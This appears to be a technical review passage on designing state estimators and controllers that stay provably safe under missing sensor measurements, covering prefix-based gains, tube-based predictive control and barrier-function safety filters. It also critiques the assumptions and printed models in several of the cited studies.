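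For each sequence, the designer computes every history of inputs and measurements that the sequence could produce. At each step, the controller keeps only the sequences that could have produced the actual history. Rutledge and Ozay call this set a belief, and it always contains the true sequence. The controller can compute its belief exactly, so the history of beliefs can replace the prefix of 1s and 0s. The gains must be the same for as long as the belief histories are the same, and the convexity theorem still applies. The gains must also work for every sequence that remains in the belief at the end.

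In one of their examples, a point moves one unit at each step and has three possible routes:

- up, up, right, down
- up, right, right, left
- up, right, left, down

The first move doesn't distinguish the three routes. The second separates the route that goes up twice from the other two, and the third separates those two. When Rutledge and Ozay added noise, the possible positions overlapped slightly, so all three routes could remain possible after two moves. The number of beliefs the designer had to consider rose from seven to nine.

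Computing the possible beliefs can take hours. For two drones that had to regain a tight formation despite a gust at an unknown time, there were only three possible sequences. Computing the beliefs took 216 seconds for a window of four steps, 2,101 seconds for five and 15,007 seconds (about four hours) for six. The linear program took at most 22 seconds. Since the number of sequences stayed at three, the extra time came from comparing longer histories. The designer does this work before the system runs.

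### Faults that change the system

Missing data involve only two modes. *Mode-Prefix-Based Control of Switched Linear Systems with Applications to Fault Tolerance* (Padmanabhan, Aspeel and colleagues, including Ozay, 2025) allows any number of modes. A mode may change the dynamics, the sensors or the effect of the inputs, and the current mode is available to the controller.

They replace Q-parametrization with system level synthesis, where the unknowns are the responses of the state and the input to each disturbance and sensor error. These responses satisfy linear equations, and the controller can be implemented from them without first recovering its gains. The matrices are again block lower triangular, so two controllers have the same gains over a shared prefix exactly when they have the same responses over it.

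Their tests use a fighter-jet model whose states are the roll, pitch and yaw rates. A fault can begin at any of 11 time steps and then persists, which gives 11 possible fault sequences. In one test, the fault adds a drift that pushes the jet towards instability. The prefix-based controller's cost was lower on average and varied less than that of a controller designed only for the healthy jet.

In the other test, two of the three sensors fail and return only noise. The worst time for this failure is step 2. The prefix-based controller kept the state within its computed bound in every run, while a version that could not use past measurements exceeded the bound at least once. These tests show the value of planning for faults and of using past measurements. Neither test includes a controller that plans for the faults but ignores their timing, so again they do not measure the value of adapting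 separately.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also suggest a way to handle faults that the controller detects a few steps late. They require equal responses for as long as the detected prefixes agree, even if the actual modes already differ. This guarantees equal gains, but it can rule out workable controllers, because a healthy and a faulty jet respond differently to the same gains. If the fault changes the dynamics and detection takes two or more steps, no controller can satisfy the requirement.

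### The cost of many patterns

For cruise control, the prefix-based program had 7,993 variables and took 0.36 seconds to solve, compared with 1,999 variables and 0.25 seconds for the worst-case word. These counts equal 4 × 1,998 + 1 and 1,998 + 1, which fits one set of 1,998 variables for each of the four patterns with a dropout, plus one variable for M2 that all the patterns share.

The number of variables therefore grows in proportion to the number of patterns, which can grow exponentially with the length of the window. If at least two of any three consecutive measurements must arrive, there are 13 possible patterns over six steps, 60 over ten and 2,745 over twenty. At 1,998 variables per pattern, twenty steps would require more than five million variables, and the actual number would be higher because each pattern needs more variables as the window lengthens.

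Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the language can become "prohibitively large" and propose limiting how much of the past the controller uses. For the two-out-of-three rule, the automaton of Hassaan and Yong needs gains for only four short paths, no matter how long the system runs.

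## From a bounded error to a safe controller

The estimators described so far bound the distance between the estimated state and the true one, but a safety rule applies to the true state. A designer can build the estimator first, then a controller that steers the estimate with a margin large enough to cover the error. This is called separate design. The alternative is direct design, which uses a single optimization to find a controller that acts on the measurements.

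### Steering by the estimate

In 2014, Mickelin and colleagues worked out a method of separate design for systems without missing data. Suppose the safe region consists of the states with Hx ≤ k, where each row of H and the matching entry of k form one linear limit. If the estimation error never exceeds ε, it is enough to keep the estimate within the tighter limits

Hᵢx̂ ≤ kᵢ − ε‖Hᵢ‖

for every row i, where ‖Hᵢ‖ is the sum of the absolute values in that row. The reason is that Hᵢx = Hᵢx̂ + Hᵢξ, and the last term is never larger than ε‖Hᵢ‖.

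The controller then has to keep the estimate inside this smaller region. Unlike the true state, the estimate is fully known. It follows the model, apart from the estimator's correction at each step. With a constant gain L and no sensor noise, this correction is L(y − Cx̂) = LCξ, which is bounded because the error ξ is bounded. Mickelin and colleagues therefore treat the correction as an unknown disturbance of limited size. Controlling a known state against a bounded disturbance is a standard problem that existing software can solve. They prove that a controller that works for the estimate also works for the real system.

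Their safety rules can require more than staying in one region. In one example, a robot patrols six squares, each one unit wide, and must keep returning to certain squares. Because the estimate can be off by up to 0.25, it has to reach a target only half a unit wide. In a simulated aircraft, the controller kept the cabin between 21 and 25 °C and followed the crew's temperature setting without a sensor for one of the air pressures. To get interesting results on limited hardware, Mickelin and colleagues made the control inputs 7.5 times as strong as in their original model.

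When data are missing, the intermediate level M2 can replace ε. Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind the car ahead. The controller must keep the estimated headway at or above 12.99 metres with the worst-case-word estimator, but only 11.15 metres with the prefix-based estimator.

The margin grows when a rule involves several states. If the headway must be at least 1.5 times the car's own speed (a gap of 1.5 seconds), the row of H contains 1.5 and −1, and the margin under the worst-case-word bound becomes 2.5 × 2.9864, or 7.47 metres. Most of this increase is unnecessary because the own-speed error is at most 0.05 m/s after the first reading and adds less than 0.08 metres, so a margin of about 3.06 metres would be enough. Rutledge and colleagues noted in 2020 that the designer can apply equalized recovery to a combination of states, which would give this smaller margin directly.

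### Why a margin is not enough

A margin alone does not prove that a safe controller exists. Suppose the estimated headway is 13 metres, just above the required 12.99, but the car ahead is stationary and the car behind is approaching at 10 m/s. If the approaching car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, which leaves a gap of about 3 metres, well below the required headway. The designer must find a set of estimated states from which some permitted input always keeps the estimate in the set, whatever the next correction is.

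Under the worst-case word, the first reading after the gap can correct the headway estimate by about 3 metres in one step. If the controller uses a fixed margin of 2.99 metres, it must keep the estimate near 16 metres before that reading, so that a downward correction still leaves 12.99 metres. This counts the same error twice, because the reading that corrects the estimate also makes it more accurate. A margin that changes from step to step avoids this double counting.

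In 2018, Rutledge and colleagues described M1, M2 and T as "contracts" that a control designer could rely on, but left the control design to future work. They deferred it again in 2019, when they proposed the same reduction to a known state with a bounded disturbance.

### Planning inside a tube

Hassaan and co-authors (2021) closed this gap with model predictive control. This kind of controller plans its inputs over several future steps, applies only the first, then plans again. Their controller plans for a noise-free copy of the system, and the true state stays within a known distance of the plan. These distances form a tube around the plan.

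The estimator, which Hassaan and colleagues designed for late and missing measurements, has a separate error bound for each step of the window. A tracking controller uses the estimate to steer the true state towards the plan, so the estimation error acts like sensor noise with a known limit. An estimate is available at every step, even when a measurement is missing, so the tracking controller can be designed as if there were no dropouts. The controller also achieves equalized recovery, but for the distance from the plan. The planner then tightens the limits on the state by the width of the tube around the plan and reserves part of the input range for the tracking controller.

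Their example has two states, which must each stay between −50 and 3, and a sensor that measures only their sum. In every window of five readings, the second can be one step late, and the third and fourth can be late or missing, which gives 18 patterns. The estimation error bounds range from 0.157 to 0.45, and the tube's half-width grows from 0.645 to 0.8135. The plan's upper limit therefore drops from 3 to 2.355 at the start of a window and to 2.1865 at its last step.

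Each plan must also end in a region where a simple feedback rule is known to keep the system within the tightened limits. With this requirement, if the first plan exists, a valid plan provably exists at every later step, which a margin alone does not guarantee. The true state also approaches a small region around the target exponentially fast. In the simulation, it took a longer path than in an earlier study without missing data but stayed within all limits. The tube must be narrow enough to leave room for a plan, which long dropouts or strong disturbances could prevent.

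Separate design can also be more cautious than necessary. The tracking controller must handle every combination of disturbance and estimation error within their bounds, but some of these combinations cannot occur because past disturbances partly cause the estimation error.

### Designing the controller directly

In 2020, Rutledge and colleagues used their linear program to design controllers as well as estimators. The state, or its distance from a planned trajectory, replaces the estimation error and must satisfy equalized recovery. The input replaces the estimator's correction and also uses prefix-based gains.

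Q-parametrization makes both the state and the input linear in the unknowns, so a limit such as ‖u(t)‖ ≤ ηu, which must hold for all possible noise, adds only more linear constraints. The program has a solution exactly when some prefix-based affine controller meets the requirements, so the designer needs no separate proof that a safe input exists during the window.

Control is harder than estimation because an estimator can correct every part of its estimate immediately, whereas a controller can act only through the machine's inputs. For example, braking changes a car's speed first and its position later.

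Rutledge and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping, where the state is the car's distance from the lane centre and its sideways speed. The window has 12 steps, and two consecutive readings may go missing, though the last always arrives. With M1 = 0.3, the program had 46,773 variables and took 2.54 seconds to solve. In simulations that varied only the dropouts, the hardest patterns brought the car close to the M2 bound, but it always returned to within M1.

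They consider the car safe if M2 is less than the width of the lane. This condition is too weak, because M2 limits the car's distance from the lane centre. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide can move only 0.9 metres from the centre before it crosses the line.

The printed lane-keeping model also cannot be the one they used. It sets the next sideways speed to −20 times the present one, plus the input. The sensor measures this speed to within 0.1, so one step later the speed would be uncertain by 2 in either direction, and no controller could bring it back within 0.3. The matrix may belong to a continuous-time model, where −20 would describe strong damping, but the lane-keeping result cannot be reproduced from the equation as printed.

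In the other control example, drones fly in a grid behind a leader through a narrow channel. The leader's motion is unknown but limited to 1.5 m/s in each direction, and the position sensors have errors of up to 0.5 metres. The printed equations omit the present position error from the update for the next one, probably by mistake. Dropouts affect only the first three of eight readings, and at least one of those three always arrives, but the worst-case word treats all three as missing. The controller designed for that word can guarantee only M2 = 2, a bound wide enough for a drone to hit the wall. The prefix-based controller guarantees M2 = 1.3, and the drones avoid both walls.

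The computation took 10.97 seconds for 4 followers, 37.02 for 9 and 113.05 for 16. These times assume that all the followers lose their readings together, with six possible patterns for the whole group. If four followers could each lose readings independently, there would be 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Both control examples and the tests of the estimators are simulations.

### Testing the assumptions

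If the actual dropouts match no pattern in the language, the guarantee no longer applies. Two missing readings in one window are enough to void it for the prefix-based cruise-control estimator. The next window may begin with an error above M1, so its guarantee fails too. The worst-case-word estimator tolerates more dropouts because it does not use the four middle readings, so its bound holds even if all four are missing.

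The estimator can detect an unexpected dropout immediately, but a prefix-based estimator has no gains for it. The designer therefore needs a fallback, such as predicting without corrections while the car slows down. The error in this mode is also predictable. If the estimator receives one reading and then nothing for five seconds, the four headway errors from the earlier table add up to about 6.5 metres.

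The estimator treats every reading that arrives as correct to within the sensor's stated error. If a radar measures the distance to a vehicle in the next lane, the estimator uses that distance as if it were the true headway. Rutledge and colleagues list glare and misidentified lane boundaries as causes of missing data in lane keeping. Glare may well leave the controller without a reading, but a misidentified boundary produces a wrong one unless the vision system rejects it. They named corrupted measurements as future work in both 2018 and 2019, and in 2018 they said the main difficulty was telling them apart from good ones.

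The estimator can use the error bound to catch some wrong readings. It can reject any reading that differs from its prediction by more than the bound and sensor noise allow, and treat it as missing. But with a bound of 2.99 metres, a headway reading that is wrong by as much as 6 metres can pass, because the estimate may be wrong in the same direction. Rejected readings count as dropouts, so they too must fit the missing-data language.

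The cruise-control example limits the lead car's acceleration to 0.1 m/s², or 0.36 km/h per second. Rutledge and colleagues justify having a limit by the driver's comfort and safety, but a driver who brakes hard can exceed this limit many times over. At 5 m/s², the acceleration term alone adds ½ × 5 × 2.5² = 15.6 metres to the headway error after 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.31 metres at 0.1 m/s². For the prefix-based estimator, whose longest gap is one second, it adds 2.5 metres instead of 0.05.

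The recovery level of 1 would also become impossible. In the last half-second step, the lead car's speed could change by 2.5 m/s before any reading showed it, so M1 would have to be at least 2.5. The larger starting error would increase the headway bounds further.

**Sensor accuracy.** The same example mentions a radar with an error of 50 centimetres and a speedometer with an error of 0.01 m/s, but the calculation uses 0.05 for both. The radar figure may be a mistake for 5 centimetres. If 50 centimetres is correct, the sums give 3.34 and 1.56 metres instead of 2.99 and 1.15.

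**The method assumes a known, affine model.** The driver's input leaves the estimation error unchanged only if the model predicts its effect exactly. The cruise-control model assumes a mass of 1,370 kg. With 300 kg of passengers and luggage, a braking force of 4,000 newtons slows the car by about 2.4 m/s² instead of 2.9. Over 2.5 seconds without readings, this adds about 1.6 metres to the headway error. The disturbance in the model affects only the lead car's speed and the headway, so it does not cover an error in the car's own acceleration. A designer can add a disturbance term for that error, and can cover mild nonlinearity in the same way, but each addition loosens the bounds.

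### Safety filters that allow for estimation error

Other recent work starts from the controller and takes the error bound as given. A safety filter checks the input that an ordinary controller requests and changes it only if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter chooses the input closest to the requested one that satisfies

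dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. Checking this condition exactly requires the true state.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes how existing remedies fail. Some filters check the condition at the estimate and add a safety term, but they tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Others require one input that is safe for every state within the error bound. Near an obstacle, some of those states may require steering left and others right, so the filter becomes too cautious.

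Their own filter assumes a known error bound for each state. It uses the worst case for the part of the condition that does not depend on the input, and the estimate for the rest. A further calculation can sometimes certify that the chosen input is safe. They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. This version has no formal guarantee, but it guided a four-legged robot through obstacles despite position errors that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter.

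Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, build a filter by strengthening the barrier condition by an amount that depends on how strongly the input affects h. They need the error bound only to work out what the filter guarantees, not to build it. If the error is small enough, the state stays in the original safe region, and for somewhat larger errors it stays in an enlarged one. In a simulated corridor, a standard filter let the robot leave the safe region with errors as small as 0.1. The strengthened filter prevented this, but with its strongest settings the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed its intended path.

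Neither of these filters guarantees that a safe input exists when the inputs are limited. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, provide this guarantee by ensuring that a backup controller can always bring the system safely to a small region where it can remain safe. Their filter simulates the backup controller and requires a whole tube around the simulated path to be safe, to allow for the estimation error. The simulation includes no future measurements, so their general formula lets the tube grow exponentially. At a growth rate of 1 per second, it would be 7.4 times as wide after two seconds. They assume a known error bound, which may change over time, and no disturbance to the state.

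In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) assume that the estimation error follows a Gaussian distribution instead of setting a fixed bound on it. They use the distribution's covariance, which describes the size and shape of the uncertainty, to calculate which states are safe. They point out that a fixed margin that is large enough now may be too small later, and that it is wasteful when the estimate is accurate. Their guarantee gives a probability of safety at each moment, not over a whole journey. If that probability were 99 per cent at each of 100 independent moments, the chance of staying safe throughout would be about 37 per cent.

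None of these four formulations includes patterns of missing measurements. In the Gaussian approach, the covariance equation assumes that measurements arrive continuously, so a different equation would be needed during a dropout. The other three could take their error bound from an equalized-recovery estimator, which would cover the dropout patterns in its language. But they work in continuous time and the estimator's bound holds only at the sampling steps, so the designer would also have to bound the error between steps. The backup method's proof would also have to be extended to allow for disturbances such as the lead car's acceleration.
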